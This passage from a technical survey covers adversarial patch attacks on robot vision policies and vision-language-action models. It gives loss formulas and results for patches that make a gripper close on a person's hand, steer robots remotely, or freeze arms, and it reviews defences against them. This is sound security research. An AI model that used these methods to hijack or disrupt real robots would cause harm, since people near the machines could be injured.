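One set of tests placed everyday images, such as barcodes and QR codes, on a simulated tabletop and searched for the worst position without changing the image. Separate tests searched for the worst lighting or the worst rotation of an object. The search resembles the cross-entropy method and tries up to 500 candidates. The table shows failure rates averaged over LIBERO's four task suites, with the rate for random settings before the rate for searched ones.

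| Model | No change | Image on table | Lighting | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24% | 33% → 71% | 38% → 63% | 56% → 83% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 21% → 56% | 26% → 48% | 42% → 68% |
| UniVLA | 7% | 14% → 64% | 13% → 35% | 50% → 88% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 12% → 46% | 5% → 12% | 35% → 86% |

The rotation results are the hardest to interpret. The search could turn an object to any orientation, including on its side or upside down, which may leave the gripper without a good grasp. A flat image on the table doesn't affect the mechanics of grasping, so the image results are better evidence that the policy itself failed.

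The image has to be placed fairly precisely. On one task suite, π0.5 failed in 75% of runs with the image near the worst position. When Liu and colleagues sampled positions from a distribution ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 17%, the same as for random placement.

### What an attack has to beat

Choosing where to put an ordinary picture raised π0.5's failure rate from 4% to 46%. If an attacker optimises both pattern and position and also reaches 46%, the pattern may have contributed nothing. The fair control is an ordinary picture of the same size, placed by a search that uses the same number of rollouts.

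Even if an adversarial patch does outperform this control, the difference may be hard to detect. Distinguishing a 60% failure rate from 46% takes about 200 runs per condition, far more than most tests on real robots include. An attacker can get clearer evidence by moving the patch around the table. An ordinary picture loses most of its effect away from the position where it causes the most failures, so a patch that keeps working across the table must owe much of its effect to its pattern.

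Robots confuse spoons with screwdrivers even without an attack, so an attacker who wants a robot to pick up a particular wrong object should choose one the robot almost never picks up by mistake.

An attack is more informative against a policy that already copes with ordinary changes in the scene, because a policy trained on one table under one set of lights may fail near almost anything unfamiliar.

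## Printed patches against object detectors, cloned policies and diffusion policies

A patch affects a robot only through the network that processes the camera image, so its effect depends on what that network outputs. An object detector outputs a position, and separate software moves the arm there, whereas a cloned policy outputs the movement itself.

### A card picker that closes on a hand

Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, attacked an industrial arm that takes a card from a person's hand. YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, divides each image from a camera on top of the gripper into cells. For each cell, it predicts a box, a score for whether the box contains any object, and a score for whether that object is a card. The software sends the centre of the best box to the arm. The arm follows this centre as it moves, and the gripper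 closes once the centre has stayed still for two seconds.

Only the centre of the bounding box guides the gripper, so if that location is wrong, the fingers close in the wrong place. A wrong label may not affect the grasp. For example, a sorting robot that mistakes a card for a ticket can still grasp it correctly and then put it in the wrong bin. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) describes a patch that changes the label YOLO gives to a car. A wrong label becomes dangerous when the detector labels something else, such as a hand, as the target.

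Jia and colleagues caused this error with a patch on the card, optimised to lower the card's scores and raise the hand's. If $o_i$ is the object score of cell $i$ and $c_i$ its card score, their losses are roughly

$$L_{\text{card}} = \sum_i [o_i-\alpha]_+[c_i-\beta]_+(o_i+c_i), \qquad L_{\text{hand}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i [o_i-\alpha]_+[\beta-c_i]_+(o_i+c_i)},$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are thresholds. The first sum covers cells where the detector finds a card. The second covers cells where it finds some other object, which they take to be the hand. Minimising the total should hide the card and make the hand stand out. Neither loss contains the box coordinates, so the location changes only because the detector picks a different box.

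The losses partly work against each other. Once the hand's card score passes $\beta$, its cell moves into the first sum, which pushes the score back down. This may be one reason the targeted attack was weaker than an untargeted version that only had to disturb the detected position. Another reason, according to Jia and colleagues, is that the detector didn't detect the hand as an object at all in some images.

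They optimised the patch on 50 photographs of different cards and hands, varied its position and size, and scanned a printed copy to correct the colours. The targeted patch moved the detection to the hand in 7 of 30 test photographs. They counted the untargeted patch as successful in all 30, but any shift qualified, even the smallest of half a pixel in images 2,000 pixels wide, so the average shift of 445 pixels is more informative than the success rate.

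On the real arm, the targeted patch made the gripper close on the person's hand in 5 of 20 attempts (a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 47%) and miss the card in the other 15. The untargeted patch succeeded in 18 of 20. Jia and colleagues define success as hitting the hand, but for the untargeted patch they probably counted every attempt in which the gripper failed to take the card. Otherwise, the untargeted patch would have hit the hand far more often than the targeted one.

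Some of these failures were probably harmless. The gripper sometimes failed to take the card even when the detector had drawn the right box, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the detected centre never stayed still for two seconds. A patch can make the gripper close on a hand only if it produces nearly the same wrong position for that long. The system stops running the detector once it decides to grasp, so nothing corrects the error afterwards.

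The hand is also holding the card, so a gripper that misses by a few centimetres may close on a finger by chance. Jia and colleagues do not report testing a random patch of the same size, so it is unclear how many of the five hits the optimisation caused.

### One perturbation for every frame of a cloned policy

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five kinds of policy trained by behaviour cloning:

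- **Vanilla behaviour cloning** predicts one action from the current image.
- **LSTM-GMM** keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a mixture of several likely actions.
- **Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC)** learns to score actions and searches among random candidates for the best one.
- **Diffusion policy** turns random noise into a sequence of actions.
- **VQ-BET** picks from a learned vocabulary of short movements and then adjusts its choice.

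For each policy they computed a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every frame:

$$\delta^\star = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[L(\pi(s+\delta),\, a)\big].$$

Here $s$ is an image from the demonstrations, $a$ the demonstrated action and $L$ the loss used to train the policy $\pi$. The perturbation covers the whole image from both cameras, not just a patch, and changes each pixel by up to 16/256, about twice the usual limit. An attacker would need access to the camera stream, and all the tests were in simulation, so the results are only indirect evidence about printed patterns.

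The table gives success rates without and with the attack, over 150 runs each.

| Policy | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a nut onto a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

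On the two harder tasks, every policy that could do the task at all failed almost completely under attack. Lifting a cube is more forgiving because the gripper can be slightly off and still succeed.

Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC resists the attack because its search for an action is random. The evidence comes from one task, since IBC could hardly do the other two even without the attack. A diffusion policy is random too, but on the lifting task it did only slightly better than VQ-BET, which uses no denoising. Both varied so much between random seeds (a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points) that the difference means little.

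Kalra and colleagues also tested each perturbation on policies other than the one they computed it on. Perturbations computed on a diffusion policy transferred best. The table compares their effect with that of random noise of the same strength.

| Target | Can: random noise | Can: perturbation | Nut: random noise | Nut: perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 72% | 1% | 64% | 4% |
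| LSTM-GMM | 83% | 11% | 41% | 0% |
| VQ-BET | 93% | 50% | 68% | 22% |
| Another diffusion policy | 99% | 0% | 96% | 12% |

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The diffusion policy still had a success rate of 87% to 93% on the nut task under perturbations computed on the other four kinds of policy. Kalra and colleagues do not determine why perturbations transfer, but all five kinds of policy use the same type of image encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into features), which probably helps.

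On the lifting task, transferred perturbations had little effect on most policies. The largest drop Kalra and colleagues report there is for LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%, a relative drop of 88%. But random noise alone cut its success rate to 41%, so much of the drop was not due to transfer.

### Why gradients through a diffusion policy are costly

Backpropagating through a diffusion policy's whole denoising chain is slow, and randomness makes the resulting gradients less useful. The policy starts from fresh noise each time, so a perturbation that spoils the actions for one noise sample may not spoil them for the next. Pushing the policy away from one good movement may also just lead it to another.

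Chen and colleagues' Diffusion Policy Attacker avoids the chain by attacking the network's noise predictions. It minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_k\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tau^\star + \epsilon_k,\ k,\ I+\delta) - \epsilon_k\big\|^2,$$

where $\tau^\star$ is a good action sequence, $\epsilon_k$ the noise added for a randomly chosen denoising step $k$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of that noise from the altered image $I+\delta$. The targeted version puts a bad movement in place of $\tau^\star$ and drops the minus sign.

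On the cube-lifting task, attacking the full chain took about 70 seconds and cut the success rate from 100% to 52%. Attacking the noise prediction took less than two seconds, and the targeted version cut the success rate to 2%. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block into place, the two methods were equally effective, so attacking the noise prediction only saved time.

Two seconds to compute a perturbation is still too slow against a robot that plans several times a second. A simulation can pause while the attacker computes, but a real arm keeps moving, so a perturbation computed in advance is more realistic.

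### Whole-image perturbations and simulated patches

Chen and colleagues also optimised patches in advance but did not print them. Each patch was the 6 cm square top of a thin box on a simulated tabletop and covered about 4% of the image. They tested the patches on policies built from a convolutional network (CNN) or a transformer. The table compares the success rates, from 50 runs each, with those for a fixed perturbation of the whole image.

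| Task and network | Clean | Random noise | Optimised whole image | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, CNN | 98% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 16% |
| Can, transformer | 92% | 88% | 10% | 94% | 44% |
| Lift, CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift, transformer | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Nut, CNN | 94% | 94% | 62% | 80% | 72% |
| Nut, transformer | 92% | 82% | 4% | 54% | 34% |
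| Hanging a tool, CNN | 80% | 72% | 0% | 56% | 48% |
| Hanging a tool, transformer | 86% | 82% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| Average | 93% | 90% | 32% | 72% | 50% |

The whole-image attack is stronger on average, and almost all of its effect comes from the optimisation, since random noise does little. A random patch, by contrast, causes about half of the average drop that an optimised patch does. The optimised patch is clearly more effective than the random one only on the can task. On the other tasks the difference is at most 20 points, and with 50 runs per condition, gaps of 8 or 10 points could easily be chance.

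The patch attack was also harder to optimise. Chen and colleagues pasted the patch into side-camera images during optimisation, with random shifts, rotations and distortions, then tested it as a solid object that was also visible to other cameras. They didn't vary the lighting or colours, so a printed copy could do worse.

### Steering a policy with four patches

Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, let a person steer a diffusion policy from a keyboard. They computed four patches in advance, one each for forward, backward, left and right. For command $c$, the loss is

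$$L_c(\delta) = -\sigma_c\ \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat a_{t,d_c}(o,\delta)\Big],$$

where $\hat a_{t,d_c}$ is the $t$-th of $H$ predicted actions along axis $d_c$, $o$ is an observation, and $\sigma_c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the direction. The loss only rewards movement in one direction, so one patch works in many scenes. Each took about ten minutes to compute, even with gradients through a shortened denoising chain, because the cost matters much less when the attacker can do the work beforehand.

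While the operator holds a key, software inserts the matching patch into every frame. The patch covers a quarter of the image and changes colours by up to 64/255. Four researchers steered the robots to targets that the policies had not been trained to reach. They succeeded in all 40 trials on each of four tasks: pushing the T-shaped block, flying a simulated drone, driving in a simulated room, and driving in a real corridor.

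The patches were less reliable on their own. In the simulated room, they shifted the predicted movement in the intended direction for only 66% to 70% of images, compared with about 50% by chance. The operator compensated by watching the robot and correcting its course. When Yin and colleagues kept one patch in place without corrections in the block-pushing task, the robot drifted further and further off course.

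Patch size also mattered. On the block-pushing task, a patch covering 3% of the image usually shifted the movement in the intended direction, but too weakly for the operator to steer. With a patch covering 11%, the operator could steer but had difficulty finishing the task.

Yin and colleagues compared this method with patches optimised to imitate what the policy would do if its goal moved. These patches failed in all 160 trials, but they were a weak baseline. At least in the block-pushing task, the policy had learned a single goal and made almost the same movements wherever the goal was, so there was nothing useful to imitate. A harder test would compare the method with replaying frames recorded while the robot was turning left or right, which an attacker with access to the video stream could do without any optimisation.

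Above all, the attacker needs the policy's weights to compute the patches, a way to edit frames between the camera and the policy, and a live view of the robot. The real robot, a wheeled base, sent its images over a wireless link to a separate computer, and an attacker could plausibly edit them on the way. But someone who can do that may also be able to send movement commands directly, so the patches matter most where the commands are better protected than the camera images. A printed sheet can't replace this setup, because the patch has to stay in one part of the image as the robot moves and change on command. A small screen fixed in front of the lens might come closer to doing both.

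### The effect of denoising on robustness

Every denoising step in a diffusion policy uses the same image features, so if the features are wrong, each step pushes the actions towards the wrong movement instead of correcting the errors of the last. Chen and colleagues found that a successful attack moved the encoder's features much further than random noise did, while a failed attack did not. They compared only two policies, but the result fits the idea that the encoder is the weak point.

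More denoising steps don't seem to protect a policy either. On the block-pushing task, Yin and colleagues' patches shifted the movement in the attacker's intended direction in 98.5% of cases for a policy with 100 denoising steps and 99% for one with 3. Their experiment on the number of steps is less relevant, because it varied the steps used to compute the patch, not the steps the robot used.

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested which steps matter most when attacking the vision-language-action model π0. The model uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to a good movement, and takes ten steps. In simulation, they pasted a patch into the wrist camera's image. When they optimised the patch against the first step alone, 99.8% of otherwise successful runs failed, compared with 78% when they optimised it against the first three steps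 together and 80% for the first five. Attacks on any one of the last four steps had almost no effect.

They attribute this to conflicting gradients. A change to the patch that increases the error at an early step can reduce it at a late one, so the gradients partly cancel when added. An error at the first step also has the most time to grow. It shrank at first, then grew about threefold, even when the later steps received clean images.

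Tae and Lee conclude that flow-matching models had seemed robust because earlier attacks ignored the denoising process. Chen and colleagues' loss samples denoising steps at random, so it may have the same conflict. If it does, an attack on only the noisiest steps would damage ordinary diffusion policies more than their results suggest.

### Where the error enters and how long it lasts

In the card picker, the patch corrupts an intermediate result, the detected box, which an engineer can inspect by drawing it on the image. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a separate hand detector could also block the grasp. A cloned or diffusion policy has no such intermediate result to check, because the error passes from the image features directly into the movement.

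The card picker has a two-second filter that screens out brief errors, but it acts fully on an error that lasts longer. The policies have no such filter, so even a brief error moves the arm. In Yin and colleagues' block-pushing task, one bad image can affect the next eight actions, though the policy may recover once the images are clean again.

Of these attacks, only the one by Jia and colleagues used a printed patch on a real arm. The closest test on a policy that controls movement directly is by Lee and colleagues, whose policy was trained with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. Their printed objects drew a real gripper to within 10 cm in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. These results and TRACO's real-arm test against a vision-language-action model make it likely that printed patches can also disrupt cloned and diffusion policies on real arms,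 but the simulated success rates don't reliably predict how often.

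## How patches mislead vision-language-action models

OpenVLA, the vision-language-action model that most of these attacks target, outputs seven tokens at each step. Three set the change in the gripper's position, three set the change in its orientation, and one opens or closes the fingers. For each movement, the model chooses among 256 equal intervals, or bins, that cover the allowed range.

Neighbouring bins stand for almost the same movement, differing by about 0.007 on a scale from roughly −1 to 1 (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*). Suppose a value of 1 means 5 cm per step, and the correct command is 0.2, or 1 cm to the right. A patch that shifts the token by one bin changes the movement by 0.35 mm, which hardly matters. A patch that shifts it to −1 sends the gripper 5 cm to the left, an error of 6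 cm. A standard attack on a classifier treats these two shifts as equally good, because the model picks a wrong token either way.

### Larger errors, wrong directions and chosen actions

Wang and colleagues (a different team from AdvGrasp's) designed three losses for this kind of output. The first, UADA, makes the error as large as possible:

$$L_{\text{UADA}} = \sum_i \Big(\sum_b p_{i,b}\,v_b - y_i^{\text{far}}\Big)^2.$$

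Here $p_{i,b}$ is the probability the model assigns to bin $b$ for movement $i$, $v_b$ is that bin's value, and $y_i^{\text{far}}$ is the end of the range further from the correct action. In the example above, moving all the probability one bin towards −1 lowers the loss by only about 1%. The loss reaches zero only if the attacker moves all the probability to the far end.

The second loss, UPA, disturbs the direction of motion. If $u$ is the correct change in position and $\hat u$ the change under attack, then

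$$L_{\text{UPA}} = \alpha\,\frac{\hat u\cdot u}{\|\hat u\|\,\|u\|} + \frac{\beta}{\|\hat u - u\|}.$$

The first term is lowest when the gripper moves in the opposite direction, and the second shrinks as the error grows. The third loss, TMA, is the cross-entropy between the model's output and tokens the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues chose zero, which stops the arm from moving along the attacked axis.

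The attackers computed one set of patches on simulated demonstrations and another on recordings of real robots. They pasted the patches into simulated camera images, away from the robot and the objects, and ran each of LIBERO's 40 tasks 50 times. The table gives failure rates for attacks on the three position tokens.

| Patch | From simulated data | From real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% |
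| Random noise | 28% | 28% |
| Standard classifier attack | 99.5% | 79% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 90% | 71% |
| TMA | 100% | 87% |

Random noise does little, so nearly all the damage comes from optimising the patch. With simulated data, the standard attack does almost as well as UADA, because both are close to the maximum. UADA's advantage appears in the second column, where the attacker used a version of OpenVLA that had never trained on LIBERO. (*When Robots Obey the Patch* studies this kind of transfer further.) UPA did worse than the standard attack in both columns, so accounting for geometry in the loss doesn't automatically make an attack stronger. The paper calls the second set of patches "physical", but these tests were all in simulation.

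For TMA, a failed task doesn't show that the robot performed the attacker's chosen action, because the failure rate also depends on whether the task needs the attacked movement. Holding one of the rotations at zero caused 68% of runs to fail, compared with 99.5% for one of the position changes.

On a real UR10e arm, a UADA patch had a success rate of just over 43% in 100 trials across three tasks. This figure is hard to interpret without the arm's failure rates on the same tasks with no patch and with a random patch. In a later test on another arm, OpenVLA failed without any patch in 28% of trials on one task and 42% on another.

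### Patches that resemble the robot

Some of the patches look like the joints of a robot arm, and Wang and colleagues suspected that they work by imitating the robot. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) found support for this in OpenVLA's encoder, which computes a set of features for each small square of the image. In squares covered by a UADA patch, these features resemble the ones that the arm normally produces.

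They also added a picture of a second arm, with no optimised pattern, to the camera image. This cut OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO from 68% to 4%, and π0's from 92% to 45%. A second arm is also a large unfamiliar object, so a picture of some other machine would have been a useful control. In a separate experiment, they penalised a UADA patch for changing the features of the real arm. With a strong penalty, the patch did little more harm than random noise.

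Their defence relies on the arm's joint sensors, which a patch cannot affect:

1. From the joint angles and the camera's calibration, the software calculates which squares should show the arm.
2. It scores every square by how much its features resemble the arm's.
3. If the arm-like squares lie too far from where the arm should be, it reports an attack.
4. It finds the squares that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them from the encoder, a few at a time, until the mismatch is small enough.

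Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, also use the arm's known position, but look for regions that attract an unusual amount of the model's attention. Their software tries nine ways of blurring, greying or painting over each region and favours the edit that most reduces attention there. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in simulation without and with each defence.

| Defence | No patch | UADA | UPA |
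|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-sensor check | 68% → 68% | 0% → 64% | 5% → 62% |
| RECLAIM | 69% → 68% | 0% → 53% | 9% → 38% |

The two teams used different patches and positions, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. In Zhu and colleagues' own comparison, an older patch remover called PAD reached 41% against UADA.

Covering part of the image does little harm by itself, since OpenVLA still succeeded in 68% of runs with a plain grey square in place of the patch. But RECLAIM can do harm when there is no attack. On long tasks with the grey square, it lowered the success rate from 53% to 28% (60 runs each).

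Wang, Xu and Li also tested their defence on a real WidowX arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. They then attacked the defence by adding the mismatch score to UADA's loss, but the resulting patches either remained detectable or lost most of their effect. The defence can still miss a patch that changes how the model represents an object rather than the arm.

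Another option is to correct the model's internal features rather than the image. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, found a feature that becomes active when a UADA patch is present, and suppressed it whenever a simple detector signaled a patch. With the patch appearing ten times per run, this raised π0.5's success rate from 26% to 32% over 500 runs, still far below its 54% without a patch. Suppressing the feature constantly lowered success under attack to 16%.

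### Patches computed from the start of a run

UADA's designers assumed that the attacker has complete recordings of the task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), the team behind AdvGrasp, assume in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. One fixed patch then has to work for the rest of the run. The attacker still needs internal information from the model, including its attention weights.

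The attention weights measure how strongly the model links each word of the instruction to each square of the image. The attacker takes the last observed frame and scores each square by its highest weight from any word. The attacker then slides a window of 3 × 3 squares across the image and places the patch where the window's total score is greatest.

Two losses then determine the pattern. One moves the model's attention for words such as "bowl" away from the objects they name. The other makes the arm's path bend sharply. The curvature of a path $\mathbf r(t)$ is

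$$\kappa = \frac{\|\mathbf r'\times\mathbf r''\|}{\|\mathbf r'\|^3},$$

which is zero on a straight line and large at a tight turn. The attacker extends the observed path in 100 random directions, fits a smooth curve through each extended path, and picks the direction $\mathbf d$ that gives the sharpest bend. The loss is $-\sum_t \cos(\hat u_t, \mathbf d)$, so the optimiser pushes each predicted movement $\hat u_t$ towards $\mathbf d$.

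When computed from 30 frames, this attack made OpenVLA fail in 81% of LIBERO runs, compared with 55% to 59% for UADA, UPA and TMA using the same frames. With 10 frames, the failure rate was 59% for this attack and 24% to 34% for the older ones. Removing either loss from the 30-frame attack reduced OpenVLA's failure rate to between 64% and 67%. Compressing or blurring the images barely helped, leaving failure rates of 79% and 80%.

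These failure rates may count only runs that would have succeeded without the patch. UADA's rate on the long tasks was only 12% after 10 frames, although OpenVLA fails in 46% of those tasks without any patch. The placement rule could also put the patch over the target object, and the comparison includes no random pattern in the same place to show how much of the harm comes from hiding part of the scene.

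The attack is also too slow to use during the run the attacker is watching. Computing a patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics card, while the longest LIBERO run lasts only 26 seconds at 20 steps a second. A more realistic attacker would watch the start of one run and place the patch before the robot repeats the task.

The team printed an 18 cm patch and mounted it facing the camera above a ROKAE arm. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. With 50 trials per condition, these drops are too large to be due to chance, but measuring how much the pattern contributed would require testing a random patch on the same mount.

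### Natural-looking patches that hold the arm still

Most optimised patches look like coloured noise, which a person would notice on a workbench. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, introduce DURA, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to make patches that look more like ordinary pictures. The attacker starts with a normal picture, partly covers it with noise, and lets the diffusion model remove the noise over 200 steps. Each step also moves the picture towards one that produces the attacker's chosen action:

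$$z_{t-1} = \mathrm{Denoise}\big(0.8\,z_t + 0.2\,z_t^{\text{clean}}\big) - s\,g_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is the diffusion model's compressed version of the picture, $z_t^{\text{clean}}$ is the compressed version at the same stage without an attack, $s$ is a step size, and $g_t$ is the gradient of a loss that measures the distance from the chosen action. Mixing in some of $z_t^{\text{clean}}$ keeps the result looking natural.

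Without access to the VLA's weights, the attacker estimates $g_t$ by trying 2,048 noisy variants and observing the predicted actions. With 100 such updates, one patch takes about 205,000 queries. Zhu and colleagues measured a quarter of a second per action for OpenVLA, so running the queries one at a time would take at least 14 hours. The attacker also has to submit images they choose to the model, so watching the robot work is not enough.

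The table gives failure rates in simulation for OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens.

| Patch | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 15% |
| Ordinary picture | 40% | 21% |
| TMA, white-box | 99.8% | 58% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |
| TMA, black-box | 42% | 31% |
| DURA, black-box | 86% | 100% |

The black-box version of TMA did little better than an ordinary picture against OpenVLA, so it was a weak baseline. Han and colleagues also measured how often OpenVLA performed the chosen action, keeping still. It did so in 25% of steps without a patch, 67% with the black-box patch and 82% with the white-box one. Failure rates were still 90% for OpenVLA and 100% for π0-FAST even after heavy image compression.

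The patches score better than older ones on software measures of image quality. A test with people would show whether anyone working near the robot would overlook the patches.

A printed DURA patch stopped a real Franka arm while it was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm resumed when somebody removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Han and colleagues report no trial count, but this pattern within one run is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop.

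### After the patch is gone

The Franka arm could resume because the patch had only held it still, but a patch that drives the arm elsewhere can cause lasting trouble. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this in simulation with OpenVLA-OFT, which plans eight actions at a time. They used EDPA, an attack from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that pushes the encoder's features away from their normal values. A patch that stayed in view cut success on LIBERO's long tasks from 91% to 9%, while a random patch cut it to 80%.

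Next, they saved the simulator's state at several moments after the patch began to affect the robot's actions. From each saved state, they removed the patch and let the same model continue. For comparison, they did the same after showing a random patch, and after adding errors to the robot's actions as large as those the attack had caused. The table shows how often the robot still completed the task after two seconds of disturbance.

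| Disturbance before removal | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 96% | 93% |
| Action errors in changing directions | 90% | 93% |
| Action errors in one fixed direction | 87% | 85% |
| Optimised patch | 36% | 39% |

On the long tasks, removing the patch after 0.4 seconds instead of two seconds left 71% of runs recoverable.

Wu and colleagues rule out several simple explanations for the patches' effect but do not identify the mechanism. Hiding part of the image, introducing errors of the same average size, and applying a steady push in one direction all did much less harm than the patches. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of time.

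Lost time is an unlikely cause, though. On the long tasks, the attack typically took effect around step 58, so about 420 of the usual 520 steps remained two seconds later. Displaced objects can't be the main cause on the goal tasks either, because the robot hardly touched anything. The most likely explanation is that the arm had reached poses that the demonstrations don't cover.

The optimised patch may also cause errors mainly in the movements that matter most, such as the gripper's height, whereas a random direction spreads them over all seven parts of the action. Replaying the errors from one attacked run in another would test this.

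A defence that only detects and masks a patch therefore has to act quickly. RECLAIM takes 0.55 seconds per action on average, but its full search for a patch, repeated every 20 steps, takes nearly six seconds. During that search, a real arm would have to pause or keep moving under the patch's influence. If detection comes late, the robot could mask the patch and then use its joint sensors to return the arm to an earlier pose. This would also test whether the arm's pose prevents recovery.

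### Retraining the encoder

Retraining a model in advance can make it less sensitive to patches. The EDPA paper's defence trains the image encoder to produce the same features for a patched image as for a clean one. Wu and colleagues tried similar adversarial training, then switched to the retrained model partway through an attack by a new EDPA patch, which stayed in view. On long tasks, the robot succeeded in 49% of runs when they switched after 0.4 seconds and 22% when they switched after two seconds, compared with 8% without retraining. Training on states that attacked robots had reached gave almost the same results, 47% and 21%. In practice, the retrained model would run from the start of the task, so there would be no such delay.

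In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train the encoder to preserve the model's attention as well as its features. They designed the method to counter their own patch, AGSD, which draws attention away from the gripper and the target. In simulation, retraining cut OpenVLA's failure rate under this attack from 100% to 29%. On a real PiPER arm with printed patches 5 to 20 cm wide, it raised the average success rate from 23% to 65%, with 100 trials per condition. The retrained encoder replaces the old one, so the robot needs no extra time to choose each action.

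## Patches that transfer to unseen models, tasks and objects

Most attacks on vision-language-action models use the weights of the model they target. When those weights are private, the attacks need a similar model with public weights as a substitute.

Patches aimed at one model's actions often transfer poorly. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) computed a UADA patch on one version of OpenVLA and tried it on eleven other models in simulation. Three other versions of OpenVLA failed in 96% of runs, but UniVLA failed in only 18% and CronusVLA in 13%, compared with 7% and 10% under random noise.

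UADA's loss pushes each movement towards one end of OpenVLA's 256 bins. UniVLA plans in a learned code for actions and CronusVLA outputs continuous movements, so neither has such bins. Models also differ in their training data and in whether they have a wrist camera.

Newer attacks therefore target something the models share. Fu and colleagues chose the robot's arm, which every model has to find in the image. Their patch disrupts the features of the real arm and also imitates an arm. It raised UniVLA's failure rate to 74%, but CronusVLA's to only 21%.

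### Attacking shared image features

*When Robots Obey the Patch* introduces UPA-RFAS, an attack on image features that uses OpenVLA as the substitute. It assumes that different models describe an image in similar ways. In one comparison, a linear map from the substitute's features explained 65% of the variance in the victim's. If $\Delta$ is the change in features that the patch causes and $A$ is the linear map, then

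$$\|\Delta_{\text{victim}}\|_2 \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta_{\text{substitute}}\|_2 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ covers what the map misses, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the factor by which the map scales a change in its weakest direction. The bound is useful only if $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is well above zero. If the models share only a low-dimensional part of their features, as the paper suggests, it would be close to zero. The experiments are therefore better support for the method than the proof.

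Let $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ be the features of image $i$ without and with the patch. The attacker repeats two steps:

1. With the patch fixed, find a barely visible change to each image (at most 2/255 per pixel) that weakens the patch's effect. This imitates a substitute with some resistance to attack.
2. With that change in place, adjust the patch to maximise $\|\tilde z_i - z_i\|_1 + 10\,L_{\text{con}} + L_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{sem}}$.

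The first term measures how far the features move. The second is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,\tilde z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau)},$$

with $\tau = 0.07$. It is large when an image's clean features resemble its own patched version less than they resemble other patched images. $L_{\text{att}}$ draws the model's attention from the instruction's words to the patch. $L_{\text{sem}}$ moves the patch's features towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left" and away from the current instruction.

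The main target model was a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO task suites. Its success rate fell from 98% to 6% with a patch computed on simulated demonstrations, and to 40% with one computed on recordings of real robots. The best older patches left it at 41% and 65%, respectively. The comparison did not include a random patch, but random patches left OpenVLA-OFT at 86% in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* and at 88% in tests by Liu and colleagues.

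OpenVLA-OFT is a descendant of OpenVLA, so this transfer is within one model family. π0 comes from a different family, and its success rate fell only from 92% to 86% and 84%.

Most of the effect comes from the two feature terms. On versions of OpenVLA-OFT each trained on one suite, the full attack reduced the success rate to 62%. Removing both feature terms raised it to 86%. Removing the attention term, the phrase term or the image-hardening step changed it by at most two points, which chance could easily produce with 400 runs.

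On a real robot, all nine attempts with the patch failed, three on each of three tasks. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could be as low as about 66%, and again there was no random patch for comparison.

### Using the public model behind the robot's model

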